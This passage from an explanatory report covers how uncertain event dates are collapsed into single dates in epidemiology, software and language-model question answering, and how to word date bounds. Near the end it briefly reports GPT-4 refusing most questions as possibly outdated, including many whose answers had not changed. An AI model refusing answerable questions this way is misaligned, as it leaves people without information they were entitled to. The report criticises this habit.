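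The loss is larger when a rule depends on the duration. If the laboratory must report any vacancy of more than 14 days to its funder, a program that uses 20 March will calculate a gap of 12 days and report nothing. But the gap is longer than 14 days if she left on or before 17 March. That covers 15 of the 18 possible days, so there is an 83% chance that the laboratory should have reported the vacancy.

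If both the start and the end of a period are uncertain, the range of possible lengths is wider. If the successor started between 1 and 10 April, the vacancy lasted between 12 and 38 days. Single dates sometimes still give an accurate duration, because their errors can cancel. If newspapers reported both the departure and the appointment exactly five days late, the difference between the two article dates would be right, but nobody could tell that from the article dates alone.

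### Why the errors do not average out

When a database stores report dates as event dates, the errors don't average out, because no correctly reported event happens after its report. Each stored date is either right or too late. Suppose a database holds 100 departures, each with its own 18-day range, and stores the last day of each range. If every day in a range is equally likely, the stored dates would be 8.5 days late on average, with a standard error of about half a day. Adding another 10,000 records would reduce the standard error, but the dates would still be about 8.5 days late on average. If the database stored the middle day instead, early and late errors would nearly cancel in the average.

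Replacing a range with a single date also affects counts by month or year. If a departure happened between 20 February and 9 March 2026, using the last day of the range counts it in March, although half of the 18 possible days are in February. Such shifts make a growing trend or a sudden cluster of events appear later than it was.

Sweden's national HIV figures, which count cases by date of diagnosis, showed a peak in 2007. In *Towards Estimation of HIV-1 Date of Infection*, Skar, Albert and Leitner (2013) used antibody levels in blood samples to estimate how long each of 819 patients had been infected. They concluded that most of the infections behind the peak had occurred in 2006. The difference came mainly from an outbreak among people who inject drugs in Stockholm, and a separate genetic analysis of the virus supported the earlier date.

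### Replacing a range with its midpoint

Statisticians call an event "interval-censored" if they know only that it happened between two observations. This is common in medical research, where a person may test negative for HIV one year and positive in a later year, or a scan may show that a tumour has grown since the previous scan. Researchers often replace the range with its midpoint and analyse that as if it were an observed date. The laboratory head's departure is also interval-censored, with the staff page as the last observation before it and the article as the first one after it.

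Replacing long ranges with their midpoints can distort a trend. In *Incidence rate estimation, periodic testing and the limitations of the mid-point imputation* (2017), Vandormael, Dobra and colleagues simulated an HIV epidemic so that they knew every true infection date. In one simulation, about 1,000 people were due for a test at the end of each of five equal intervals, and the true rate of new infections was stable. The researchers made people miss tests at random, replaced each range with its midpoint, and compared the resulting infection rates with the true ones. They repeated this 1,000 times.

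| Share of tests attended | Error in first interval | Error in third interval | Error in fifth interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | −3% | 0% | +1% |
| 60–79.9% | −21% | +10% | −9% |
| 40–59.9% | −37% | +31% | −27% |
| 30–39.9% | −45% | +48% | −41% |

Using the midpoint of each range as the infection date made a stable epidemic seem to grow and then shrink, because the midpoints of long ranges cluster in the middle of the study. Someone tested only at the start and the end is given an infection date halfway through, no matter when they were infected, so the early and late intervals lose cases to the middle ones. In a simulated treatment trial, the same method exaggerated the benefit by up to 46% in the first interval and by about 3% in the last.

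Choosing a random day within each range largely removed the problem. In the simulation with the stable rate, the error stayed below 3% in every interval, even when people attended only 30 to 40% of their tests. However, a random day is a poor estimate for one person. For the laboratory head, it would be wrong by 6.0 days on average, compared with 4.5 for the middle of the range. Random days work for groups because they spread the events across all the possible days. Repeating the random choice many times also shows how much the result depends on the unknown dates.

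The apparent trend in new HIV infections depended on the choice of method in a study of about 17,400 adults in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, whose ranges averaged 3.2 years. Midpoints made infections appear to rise after 2004 and then fall sharply in the last three years, while random dates made the rate look fairly stable. *HIV incidence declines in a rural South African population* (Vandormael, Cuadros and colleagues, 2020) later found a decline between 2014 and 2018, of 25% among women and 49% among men. It drew 300 sets of possible infection dates, using factors such as age to decide which dates were more likely. Midpoints would have been weak evidence for this decline because they can produce one where none exists.

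#### When the midpoint does little harm

The first row of the table suggests that if people attend at least 80% of their tests, most ranges are no longer than a single interval, so the midpoint cannot move an event far. The effect on an analysis depends on how long the range is compared with the periods it uses. Replacing an 18-day range with its midpoint would barely affect a count of departures per decade, but it could easily make a weekly count wrong.

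The reason for an observation's timing also matters. Skar and colleagues found that infection fell, on average, at the midpoint between tests for 718 people tested on a regular schedule, never more than a year apart. For 350 Swedish patients diagnosed through ordinary health services, infection tended to fall much closer to the first positive test. People often seek a test because of a recent risk, so the event affects when it is observed. News articles are probably similar, since a departure prompts somebody to write about it. The midpoint between a staff page and an article may therefore be too early an estimate of the departure date.

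Some questions are less sensitive to the exact day. *On window mean survival time with interval-censored data* (Iijima, Momozaki and Ando, 2025) compares three ways to estimate the average time that cancer patients spend without their disease getting worse during a chosen part of a trial. One method used the midpoint of each range, one used the date of the scan that revealed the change, and one used the full range. In 10,000 simulations for each setting, the midpoint and full-range methods had almost the same overall error, while the date of detection generally did worse. The full-range method still had less systematic bias when the chosen period began halfway through the follow-up, but the researchers preferred the midpoint because it makes the margin of error easier to calculate.

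*Estimation of colorectal adenoma recurrence with dependent censoring* reports that using midpoints as dates can bias estimates for early in a trial, but not estimates of the share of patients whose growths have returned by the end, provided that the timing of check-ups is unrelated to the risk. A growth that returned before the last check-up counts toward that share regardless of the day it returned. Similarly, the answer to "Had the laboratory head left by the end of March?" is the same for all 18 possible days.

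The midpoint can be more accurate than the report date and still be far from the truth. *Antiretroviral Treatment Cohort Analysis Using Time-Updated CD4 Counts* simulated tuberculosis rates among HIV patients with different levels of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. For patients with the fewest CD4 cells, the true rate was 21.7. Using the date of each measurement gave 11.25, and using the midpoint between measurements gave 13.2. As patients recover under treatment, their counts rise on some unknown day between two measurements. Dating the rise too late probably adds time when patients were healthier to the low-count group, which lowers that group's apparent rate. This is an error in duration, like the one in the laboratory's vacancy.

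The relationship between two uncertain times is even harder to estimate. *Proportional Hazards Regression for Interval‐Censored Outcomes With an Interval‐Censored Covariate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to study whether the time that treatment takes to suppress HIV predicts how soon the virus returns after treatment stops. Replacing both ranges with their midpoints biased the estimated relationship. It also made the margins of error too small, because the analysis treated guessed dates as known. In about 28% of cases the virus had not yet been suppressed at the last check, so the range had no end and no midpoint. The analysis used the date of the last check instead, which made the time to suppression too short.

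The two replacements biased the estimate in opposite directions. Shortened suppression times made the relationship look stronger, while coarse dates for the virus's return mixed up the order of events and made the relationship look weaker. More frequent checks for the return reduced the second error but not the first, so the overall bias grew. Better dates for one event can make a result worse if the dates for the other remain poor.

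### Placeholder dates in software

A placeholder date is a full date that software or a researcher fills in when the day is unknown. Some placeholders follow a sensible rule and cause little error. *Incidence of self-reported tuberculosis treatment with community-wide universal testing and treatment* describes a trial in Zambia and South Africa in which researchers entered the 15th when a participant knew only the month and year treatment had started. In a 31-day month, the 15th is off by an average of 7.8 days if every day is equally likely. If the participant didn't know the month either but had attended two visits in a row, the researchers used the midpoint between the visits.

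A bare year leaves much more room for error. *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* replaces it with 15 June, a date the developers chose by hand. If an event is equally likely to fall on any day of the year, that placeholder is wrong by 92 days on average and by up to 199. The system also uses a three-year window for "before". For "before March 2026", this window leaves out anything from 2022 and wrongly includes March 2026 itself.

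Passages without a date get 1 January 1970, the day from which many computer systems count time. In one collection of 5,931 passages, 11.2% had this placeholder. Another 11.1% had a real year from the wrong event, the birth of the person they describe, because the system stores the first date it finds in a passage.

These stored dates affected the search results. The developers tested a simple filter that kept only passages dated within two years of the year in the question. On 500 questions, an average of 39.2% of the passages containing the answer appeared among the top five results. A search that ignored dates reached 46.8% because it did not discard useful passages for having a 1970 date. But the filter selected a sentence with the right answer slightly more often, for 27.0% of questions compared with 26.0%. The developers' own method, which also looked for dates inside the passages,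 reached 48.8% on the first measure and 29.6% on the second.

On a different test, in which each stored date was the actual date of the fact, the same filter gave exactly the right answer to 93.5% of 77 questions, compared with 64.9% for the search without dates. Single dates are attractive mainly because a program can sort them, subtract them and compare them with a limit in one step, without special rules for open ranges or overlaps. If the stored dates are accurate enough for the task, replacing a range with a single date loses little.

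Someone who doesn't know the rule can misread a stored date. "In 2026" and "on 15 June 2026" are both stored as 2026-06-15, and once the original wording is gone, no calculation can tell them apart. Likewise, 2026-03-20 could stand for a departure on that day, between 3 and 20 March, or at any time before the article.

Readers may be able to tell that a large collection contains placeholder dates, but not which records have them. If 3,650 events are spread evenly over a year, about ten should fall on 15 June. If 200 are recorded on that day, roughly 190 of those dates are probably placeholders, but they look the same as the ten real ones. Deleting all 200 would lose the real dates, and keeping them would leave about 190 false ones in the data.

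Software can keep most of the convenience of a single date by storing a placeholder separately from the range that the evidence supports. A record of the laboratory head's departure could have 11 March as a date for sorting, 3 March as the earliest possible date and 20 March as the latest. For an open range, either the earliest or the latest date would be left empty. A timeline could sort by the placeholder but display "between 3 and 20 March", and a program calculating the length of the vacancy could use the earliest and latest dates.

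## How language models misread dated evidence

To work out a date range correctly, a language model has to distinguish event, publication and collection dates. Models do not always do this, and several studies from 2026 show what happens when they fail.

### Swapping two collection dates

Oh and colleagues tested the effect of collection dates by changing only those dates. The model had to state a fact as of a particular day, given excerpts from two versions of the same Wikipedia page. In one example, the question is which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. A version from 30 August 2024 lists him with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and a version from 8 July 2025 lists him with the Boston Bruins. Both versions existed by 16 July and the newer one is the better guide, so the expected answer is the Bruins.

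Each excerpt carried the time of its revision and an assigned collection date. In one arrangement, the newer version had the collection date 16 July, the day in the question, and the older version had 17 July. In the other, the researchers swapped the dates. Neither text changed, so the answer should stay the same. The prompt explained that record dates are not event dates and that a program may fetch a version some time after its revision.

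The swap lowered accuracy on 595 pages by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points in five open-weight models. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3% and Phi-4 from 51.0% to 3.7%. In most of the newly wrong answers, the models gave the older fact, such as the Blue Jackets, so the share of answers matching the older version rose by 37.6 to 49.8 points.

The researchers repeated the test on 128 other pages and added conditions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the last column, the older version again had the question's date, but the prompt told the model not to use collection dates to choose between versions.

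| Model | No collection dates | Newer version has the question's date | Older version has the question's date | Older version has it, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.3 | 64.5 | 26.2 | 23.8 |
| Phi-4 | 46.9 | 50.0 | 7.0 | 5.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 60.9 | 64.1 | 16.4 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 68.4 | 67.6 | 27.0 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.5 | 73.4 | 20.3 | 23.4 |

With the instruction, the swap still caused losses of 37.9 to 50.8 points. A note that both excerpts were archived versions of the same page did not help either, and losses in that test were 42.2 to 57.8 points.

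Including a collection date in the prompt added at most about three points when the date pointed to the right version, but took away 35 or more when it pointed to the wrong one. A developer therefore loses little by leaving the collection date out when a source has a reliable publication date.

A program often fetches both versions on the same day. Oh and colleagues also tested this case, using the actual collection date of 11 October 2026, which was at least 178 days after the dates in the questions. Accuracy was 3.5 to 15.2 points lower than with no collection dates, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the five models. In two of those three, writing "unknown" in place of the date also lowered accuracy, so the extra field may distract the models regardless of what it contains.

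### Which dates mislead the models

One possible explanation is that models tend to choose whichever version a program fetched first. In the main test, the version with the question's date was always fetched first. The researchers ran another test on 497 pages, using the day in the question and the day before it, so that the matching version was fetched later. The swap still lowered scores by 29.0 to 39.6 points.

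The effect also appeared when the dates were close but not identical. When one version had a collection date one day after the question's date and the other seven days after, four of the five models lost 28.2 to 38.9 points of accuracy if the older version had the closer date, while Qwen2.5-7B was unaffected. Losses were also large when the question's date used the name of the month instead of digits, so models were not just matching identical strings. But when both collection dates fell months after the question's date, swapping two dates a week apart changed accuracy by no more than 6.2 points.

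The models made the same error on fictional records, so it did not depend on what they remembered about real people. The researchers wrote 128 of these records, for example about a company that moves its headquarters. Without collection dates, the models answered 96.9 to 100% of the questions about them correctly. The swap lowered accuracy by 92.2 to 95.7 percentage points, perhaps because these short records contained no other clues about the order of events. A Wikipedia page often lists a player's former teams, which can help a model tell which version is newer.

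The models treated a record collected close to the day in question as a description of that day. This confuses the time a text was collected with the time its contents were true. The experiments do not show how the confusion arises inside a model.

The label on the date made little difference. In a related test on the 595 pages, the researchers first gave each version a date that pointed to the right answer, then gave both versions the same date. For questions about the later day, this change lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 25.4 points when the date was labeled a collection date, by 7.3 to 32.5 points when it was labeled a publication date, and by 7.6 to 25.4 points when the prompt described it as administrative and irrelevant. The models therefore used the date even when the prompt described it as irrelevant. These losses partly reflect the removal of a helpful hint, so they are not comparable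 with those from the swap.

The same mistake could affect the laboratory example if someone asks who headed the laboratory on 25 March. A search tool supplies the staff page of 3 March, fetched on 25 March, and the article of 20 March, fetched on 26 March. A model that made this mistake would name the former head. If it then worked out a range of dates for her departure, it might use 25 March as the earliest possible date, which would contradict the article.

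That last step goes beyond the experiment, which tested what answer a model chose, not how it reported a range. The questions were about facts such as a player's team, and the prompt required the shortest possible answer. The researchers chose the collection dates to expose the error, so the losses do not show how often it happens in ordinary use.

### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning before answering reduced the error in one model, Qwen3.5-35B, which can run with or without a "thinking" stage where it writes out intermediate steps. On the 128 pages, with other settings equal, thinking cut its loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points. But reasoning alone does not guarantee a small loss. Two other models also reason before answering, and Ministral-3-14B lost 13.1 points while Nemotron-3-Nano lost 51.8.

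Two stronger commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, lost between 0.4 and 2.3 points on the same pages, too little to distinguish from no loss. On the fictional records, both answered every question correctly at their high reasoning setting. At the low setting, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14.1 points, but 99.6% of its answers still contained the right fact. Most of the answers that lost credit added text or mentioned both the old and the new fact.

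Both commercial models always reason to some extent, so the test cannot separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between models. It suggests that the problem mainly affects smaller or older models. Anyone building a system on such a model can run the same check by swapping the collection dates and seeing whether the answers change.

Software can also choose which version of a page to give the model. For questions about the earlier of two days, Oh and colleagues supplied only the latest version that existed by that day. Accuracy was 15.0 to 30.9 points higher than when they supplied both versions without collection dates. This method works only if the software can identify the two texts as versions of the same page, and the method can discard a later correction of an earlier mistake.

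### The year a model takes as the present

A model also needs to know today's date to interpret many questions. A prompt can change the year a model states while hardly changing the year its verb tenses imply. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on OLMo2-1B, a small open model they had trained to expect a standing instruction giving the current year. They tried 351 different years, from 1900 to 2250. The instruction changed the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by the model's tenses matched the instruction in only 1.7% and always stayed between 2019 and 2030.

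The 1.7% probably makes the problem look worse than it is in normal use, because few people tell a model that the year is 1900 or 2250. In a separate set of eight target years, the tenses matched the instructed year exactly when it was 2029 and were three years off when it was 2017. But the mismatch also appeared in newer and larger models. Qwen3.5-9B stated the instructed year every time, but its tenses matched for 1.1% of the years. Qwen3.5-27B had the best result for tenses, at 53.3%.

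The current year a model states and the one its verb tenses imply seem to come from different stages of training. A model learns which tenses go with which years from the text in its first stage. In OLMo2-1B, the year implied by the tenses moved from 2021 to 2023 when that stage switched to a second collection of text. The stated year became consistent only later, after training on example instructions and answers. When the researchers shifted every year in those examples, the stated year shifted too, but the tenses matched the new year in only one of eight models. Editing the model's weights worked better for changing the tenses but left the stated year almost unchanged.

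This could matter for words such as "recently" and "last month", whose meaning depends on the current date. Suppose someone asks on 30 March 2026 who has left the laboratory recently, and a search finds one departure from May 2024 and another from March 2026. A model might state today's date correctly and still treat the 2024 departure as recent, because it uses language as if the date were earlier. It might also mistake a report from 2026 for a plan. This is an inference from the results on verb tense, since van Adrichem and colleagues did not test "recently" or "last month" or ask models to date events.

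The inference applies less to a model that works out the date explicitly. If the model writes down that today is 30 March 2026 and then calculates that "last month" means February, it relies on the stated year, which a prompt can usually change. When the phrase appears inside an article, the model must count from the day the article was written, not from today.

Older models struggled with relative dates. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) replaced the year at the end of questions with a phrase such as "17 years ago". Six models then got wrong between 28% and 50% of the questions they had answered correctly with the year.

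A model that is good at date arithmetic can still get a date wrong by counting from the wrong day. In *ChronoSense*, Islakoglu and Kalo (2025) tested models on simple date arithmetic, such as whether an event that first occurred in 1909 and recurs every 12 years took place in 1921. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 55% of the time when it answered directly and 99% when prompted to think step by step.

### Old facts and new dates in search results

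Search tools give a model recent sources, but they also return older pages that contradict them. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses 144 questions about fast-changing facts, collected from three existing tests. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, answered 48.6% correctly from memory and 70.1% with its own search tool. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 64.6%. With three other search tools, GPT-5.4 scored 36.1 to 43.1%, worse than it did without searching.

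To find out why answers were wrong, the researchers first checked whether the search results contained the necessary information. They then ran the model again with only the right documents. If it answered correctly, they put the other search results back and ran it again. If it then failed, the other documents had misled it.

Most of the reviewed failures came after the search. For GPT-5.4, 88.9% involved a mistake in using the documents, and 27.8% involved a poor search query or missing evidence. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Each model's figures add up to more than 100% because one answer can fail in both ways. More searching would therefore not have fixed most of these errors.

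A common shortcut is to trust the newest document. A model could succeed this way in two earlier tests that Hu and colleagues examined, because nearly all the misleading documents were older than the right one. The shortcut fails when a newer page answers a slightly different question. In one of their examples, pages from before February 2024 list two people as tied for the most Album of the Year wins, while a 2026 page lists Taylor Swift as having the most, but only among artists.

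The researchers built a harder test with fixed sets of documents. Some misleading documents were old pages with new publication dates and unchanged text, as when a website republishes old news to attract readers. Others contained invented facts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from two models. The number of misleading documents was similar in each row after the first.

| Documents supplied | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
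|---|---|---|
| Only the right documents | 70.8 | 70.1 |
| Also outdated pages | 64.6 | 63.9 |
| Also outdated pages and pages on slightly different questions | 55.6 | 61.8 |
| All of these kinds, plus republished and invented pages | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 |

Outdated pages alone did limited damage, presumably because their dates showed they were old. The much larger losses in the last two rows come from republished and invented pages together, so the test does not isolate the effect of a false publication date. A separate test gives a better indication of that effect. When the researchers swapped the dates of correct and outdated documents without changing their text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the web domains of correct and misleading documents lowered it by 23.6 points.

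Relying on a publication date is often sensible, unlike relying on a collection date, but it leads to errors when a page is redated without being updated. If a website republished an old profile of the laboratory head on 25 March, a model that relied on the new date would conclude that she still held the job that day. To avoid this error, the model would have to determine whether the profile or the article of 20 March was written later.

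Asking models to judge each document before answering raised their scores on the set with republished and invented pages, from 43.1% to 57.6% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 43.1% to 59.0% for Qwen3.8-27B. Both models still scored more than ten points lower than they did when given only the right documents. The study did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, and most of its questions were about a current fact, not the date of an event.

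### Rules that change on known dates

Models also make mistakes when the dates are exact. Laws and tax rules change through amendments with stated effective dates, and the earlier rule remains the correct answer for the period before the change. Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, wrote 3,050 questions about 644 customs documents that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. A typical question describes a situation on a given date and asks which duty rate applied.

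Nine models answered questions from memory, with search results, and with the documents that contained the answer. Better evidence helped, but the best average score was only 68.5%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the documents. The same model scored 57.1% with search results and 35.4% from memory. When an answer required one date, a wrong date meant a score of zero even if the rest was right.

The table shows the best score of any model on four kinds of question, in percent.

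| Task | From memory | With search results | With the right documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the rule in force on a given date | 46.4 | 66.7 | 75.3 |
| Find the rule in force some time after a given date | 12.4 | 48.0 | 68.0 |
| Put several changes in order | 27.1 | 31.4 | 66.7 |
| Find the right rule when the prompt asserts a wrong one | 7.9 | 25.1 | 27.6 |

The second task used phrases such as "three years later", so the model had to calculate a date and then find the rule for it. Models often gave a correct date but attached it to the wrong change. A model could make the same kind of error with the laboratory by reporting 20 March as the day she left, when it is the day the article appeared.

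The models' ability to put changes in order suffered most when they had only search results. The search tool matched passages by meaning and ignored their dates, so it missed some of the changes. A model can't order events missing from its evidence, and a missing source can also leave a date range wider than necessary.

In the last and hardest task, the prompt began with a confident but wrong statement of the rule, as might happen if a user pasted in an outdated document. Even when the correct passages appeared above this statement, no model answered correctly in more than 25.1% of cases. An outdated staff page in a prompt could have a similar effect, although the study did not test this.

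These documents were unusually hard to read because they mix Bangla and English, and 97% give dates in two calendars. That difficulty cannot fully explain the errors, because Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, given search results, answered 94.1% of questions correctly when they depended on a single document. Its score fell to 62.0% when it had to work out which of several versions applied on a given date. The amendments stated exact dates, so the study tested whether models chose the right period, not whether they could report an uncertain date.

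### Dating events from memory

In early 2025, Wallat and colleagues asked six models to date events from Wikipedia's pages about individual years between 1750 and 2023. GPT-4 gave the right year for 77.0% of events and the right day for 56.3%. Llama 3.1 8B gave the right year for 52.8% and the right day for 13.0%. When Llama got the year wrong, its answer tended to be too recent, in the worst case by more than 300 years.

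These models are far behind current ones, so their scores are only of historical interest, but the gap between the year and day scores is still instructive. The prompt asked for dates in day-month-year format, which encouraged a model to invent the day and month when it could supply only the year. "In 1995" would have been a more honest answer.

*It's High Time* warns that most systems that answer questions about time treat every date as exact, which can make their answers overconfident, and that the problem grows when they use an uncertain date in later calculations. The survey recommends tests that give credit for appropriate uncertainty. Tests that accept only one date, and training that rewards success on them, may encourage models to name a day. Asking for a range does not fully solve the problem, because models often make numerical ranges too narrow.

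None of the studies cited here measures how often a model turns "on or before" into a single date. They show that models can confuse kinds of date or choose the wrong period, which makes this error plausible. To measure it, researchers could give models articles that say someone "has left", ask when the person left, and count how many answers give the publication date as the day of departure. They would also need articles that state the exact day, to check that a model was not answering "on or before" every time.

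## Choosing what to report and how to word it

A model that has worked out that the laboratory head left between 3 and 20 March still has to choose how much of that range to report. The choice depends on what the sources support and what the reader will do with the answer. The table lists the main options.

| Answer | Evidence it needs | Reader it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Bound: "on or before 20 March" | one dated report that she has left | someone who needs to know whether she had left by a certain day |
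| Closed range: "between 3 and 20 March" | a dated source for each limit | someone calculating a duration or an order of events |
| Coarser date: "in March 2026" | a range that lies entirely within the month | someone who wants only a rough date |
| Best estimate: "probably 17 to 20 March" | a range and a reason to favour some of its days | someone who has to plan or pick a day |
| Single date: "on 18 March" | a reliable source that states the day | anyone who asks for the day |
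| "Unknown" | no usable limit | someone who can look elsewhere |

Someone deciding on 25 March whether to address a letter to her needs to know only that she had gone by the 20th. "In March 2026" is also true, because the whole range lies in March, but it covers 31 days instead of 18 and omits that bound. It would be precise enough for a short biography. If the range ran from 20 February to 9 March, naming either month could be wrong, and "in early 2026" would be better.

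People also adjust how coarse their answers are. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked 44 students 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the date of the first transatlantic flight. The students chose a scale for each answer, such as century, decade or exact year. On every scale except the coarsest, which always contained the answer, they were right 37 to 56% of the time. If they had used one scale throughout, their accuracy would have ranged from 67% on the second-coarsest to 5% on the finest. They chose coarser answers when they knew less, but still missed about half the time.

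Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people want their answers to be both informative and likely to be correct, but those who know little often can't manage both. Their participants then tended to give a more precise answer than their confidence justified. When "don't know" was an option, they could use it to avoid the conflict. For a model, "unknown" is a good answer when even the narrowest range it can support would be useless. It is worse than a useful bound, because "I don't know when she left" leaves out that she had left by 20 March.

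### When a best estimate is justified

A best estimate needs some reason to think that certain days in the range are more likely than others. For news, the usual reason is the reporting lag. Assume that newspapers report half of such departures on the same day, and that the chance halves with each further day. If the article of 20 March was the first report, the probability that she left k days earlier is

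P(lag = k) = (1/2)^(k + 1).

That gives 50% for 20 March, 25% for 19 March, 12.5% for 18 March and 6.25% for 17 March, which add up to 93.75%. The staff page rules out lags of more than 17 days, but they are so unlikely under this assumption that excluding them changes the total by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

A good answer is "on or before 20 March, probably within the few days before". "Probably between 17 and 20 March" is slightly clearer, because "the few days before" might seem to exclude the 20th, which is the most likely day.

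The same assumption makes the article's date a much better guess. Naming 20 March would be right half the time and off by one day on average, compared with 5.6% of the time and 8.5 days if every day in the range were equally likely. The whole improvement comes from this assumption about newspapers, so a model that relies on it should say so.

The next table shows how the estimate changes with the share of departures reported on the same day. In the second row, each day is 20% less likely than the day after it, and in the third row 10% less likely.

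| Share reported the same day | Chance that she left on 17–20 March | Days up to 20 March needed for at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 17–20 March |
| 20% | 60% | 11–20 March |
| 10% | 40% | 7–20 March |
| No lag assumed, all days equally likely | 22% | 4–20 March |

In the last two rows, "probably within the few days before" would be wrong, and the model should give only the range.

The lag also matters only if the article was among the first reports. A story about the laboratory's budget that mentions in passing that she "has left" could appear at any time after she went. Suppose a model judges that there is a 70% chance that the article was the first report and a 30% chance that it was a later mention, for which all 18 days are equally likely. The chance that she left between 17 and 20 March is then

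0.7 × 93.75% + 0.3 × 22.2% ≈ 72%.

"Probably" is still fair at 72%, but "almost certainly" is not.

### Estimating the reporting lag

The most direct way to estimate a lag is to collect similar events whose dates are known from official notices and count the days from each event to the earliest report that the search tool returns. If 36 of 40 earlier departures had a report within three days, that suggests a 90% chance that this departure happened between 17 and 20 March.

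Estimates from small samples are imprecise. If newspapers covered 20 of the 40 departures on the same day, the true share could plausibly be from 35 to 65%. The chance for 17 to 20 March, calculated with the same kind of formula, would then be between 82 and 98%.

The sample can also be misleading in several ways:

- A famous company may announce a departure within the hour, while a small laboratory may never announce one. People with well-documented departure dates are probably more prominent than average, so the estimated lag may be too short.
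- A sample of last week's departures contains only those that somebody reported within a week. It is safer to use departures from at least several months ago, when the slow reports have had time to appear.
- Newspapers often report a planned departure before it happens. These cases have a negative lag and need a separate count.
- Weekends matter. 20 March 2026 was a Friday, but a report on a Monday might well concern somebody whose last day was the Friday before.

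Figures for news in general are not a substitute. Reimers and colleagues included old events mentioned as background when they calculated the share of events that fell on the document's own date. Pustejovsky and Stubbs give the periods that readers assume, not measured lags.

### How long an old report stays true

Sometimes the latest source is an old report that someone still held a post. Suppose a profile from March 2025 identifies a woman as the head of a laboratory, and a year later someone asks whether she still has the job. The profile sets the earliest possible date for her departure, but it can't show whether she has left. Any estimate of whether she has left must be based on how long people usually stay in such posts.

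Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, use a simple model in which a fact changes at a constant rate λ. The probability that it still holds after a time τ is

P(still true) = e^(−λτ).

If the laboratory has changed its head four times in 20 years, the rate is 4 / 20 = 0.2 changes a year.

| Age of the report | Chance that she is still head |
|---|---|
| 17 days | 99% |
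| 6 months | 90% |
| 1 year | 82% |
| 3 years | 55% |
| 5 years | 37% |

With the one-year-old profile, a model could reasonably answer, "She was head in March 2025 and probably still is." With a profile from 2021, it should give only that date and say it found nothing later.

Merimi and colleagues count the age of a fact from the day somebody last verified it, which may be earlier than the date on the page. They also add the time between the answer and its use. If a reader plans to invite the laboratory head to a conference in six months, even a report checked today leaves a 10% chance that she will have left by then. In their tests, a model made choices that later news could overturn, such as booking a restaurant in a district that then lost power. When it had perfect evidence at the time of the choice but no later news, it was right in 36% of cases in one test and 50% in another, exactly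 the shares of choices that the researchers had designed to remain valid.

The formula gives the chance before anyone learns that she has left. Suppose the staff page is dated 3 March 2026, but nobody had checked its list since 3 September 2025. Before the article appeared, there was a 90% chance that the page was still right. Once the article shows that she has left, the page is much weaker evidence that she left after 3 March. If she was equally likely to leave on any of the 199 days from 3 September to 20 March, there is only a 9% chance that she left in the last 18. A short reporting lag would then be the main reason to think that she left recently.

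A constant rate also ignores how long she has already served. That is reasonable if people leave at unpredictable times, but not if every head serves a fixed five-year term. Someone appointed in spring 2021 would then very likely stay through 2025 and leave in spring 2026. *Chronocept* (2025) allows for more varied patterns by describing a statement's validity as a curve over time, with a location, spread and skew.

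Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained a small language model to predict how long a statement would remain true. They used its predictions to lower the confidence of two question-answering systems that had learned their facts in 2018 and received questions in 2021. About half of the 322 answers had changed by then. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 26.5 to 13.1 percentage points for one system and from 43.3 to 23.5 for the other. Setting confidence to zero for only the answers that had changed would have reduced the gaps to 11.6 and 17.2 points, so the predictions achieved most of that improvement. The method did not consider when a fact had begun, which Zhang and Choi list among its limitations.

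When tested, GPT-4 declined to answer 86% of the questions because its information might be out of date, including 79% of those whose answers had not changed. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result shows how a model can get into the habit of answering "unknown". An answer with a date, such as "as of 2018", would have been more useful.

When a model can look up only some facts, the history of a post can help it choose which ones to check. In a simulation in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a rule based on how often a fact had changed found 49% of the outdated facts while checking 20% of all facts. A measure of the model's own uncertainty found 45%, and a classifier that used the model's internal activity found 63%.

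### Wording a bound

Several common phrases can express a latest possible date, and some are easier to misread than others.

| Wording | Literal meaning | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| "She left on or before 20 March" | she left on 20 March or an earlier day | she left close to 20 March |
| "She had left by 20 March" | the same | she left close to 20 March |
| "She left no later than 20 March" | the same | she had a deadline to leave |
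| "As of 20 March, she was no longer head" | she did not hold the post that day | her departure took effect that day |
| "The press first reported her departure on 20 March" | the earliest report has that date | she left that day |
| "She left around 20 March" | she left near that day, before or after | – |
| "She probably left on 20 March" | that one day is more likely than not | a source points to that day |

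"Around" does not express a bound, and "probably on 20 March" is too strong because even the favourable lag assumption gives that day only a 50% chance. "First reported on" is justified only after a thorough search, so "the earliest report I found is from 20 March" is safer.

"As of" works when it describes a situation. But "She left as of 20 March" can be read as naming the day she left, because employment notices usually use "as of" to give the day a change takes effect. "Before 20 March" is also a mistake, since it excludes the 20th.

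The most common misreading, that "by 20 March" means shortly before the 20th, has a good explanation in the philosophy of language. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argues that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating with them. They expect the speaker to follow four kinds of rule, which he calls maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation needs.
- Quality: say only what you believe and have adequate evidence for.
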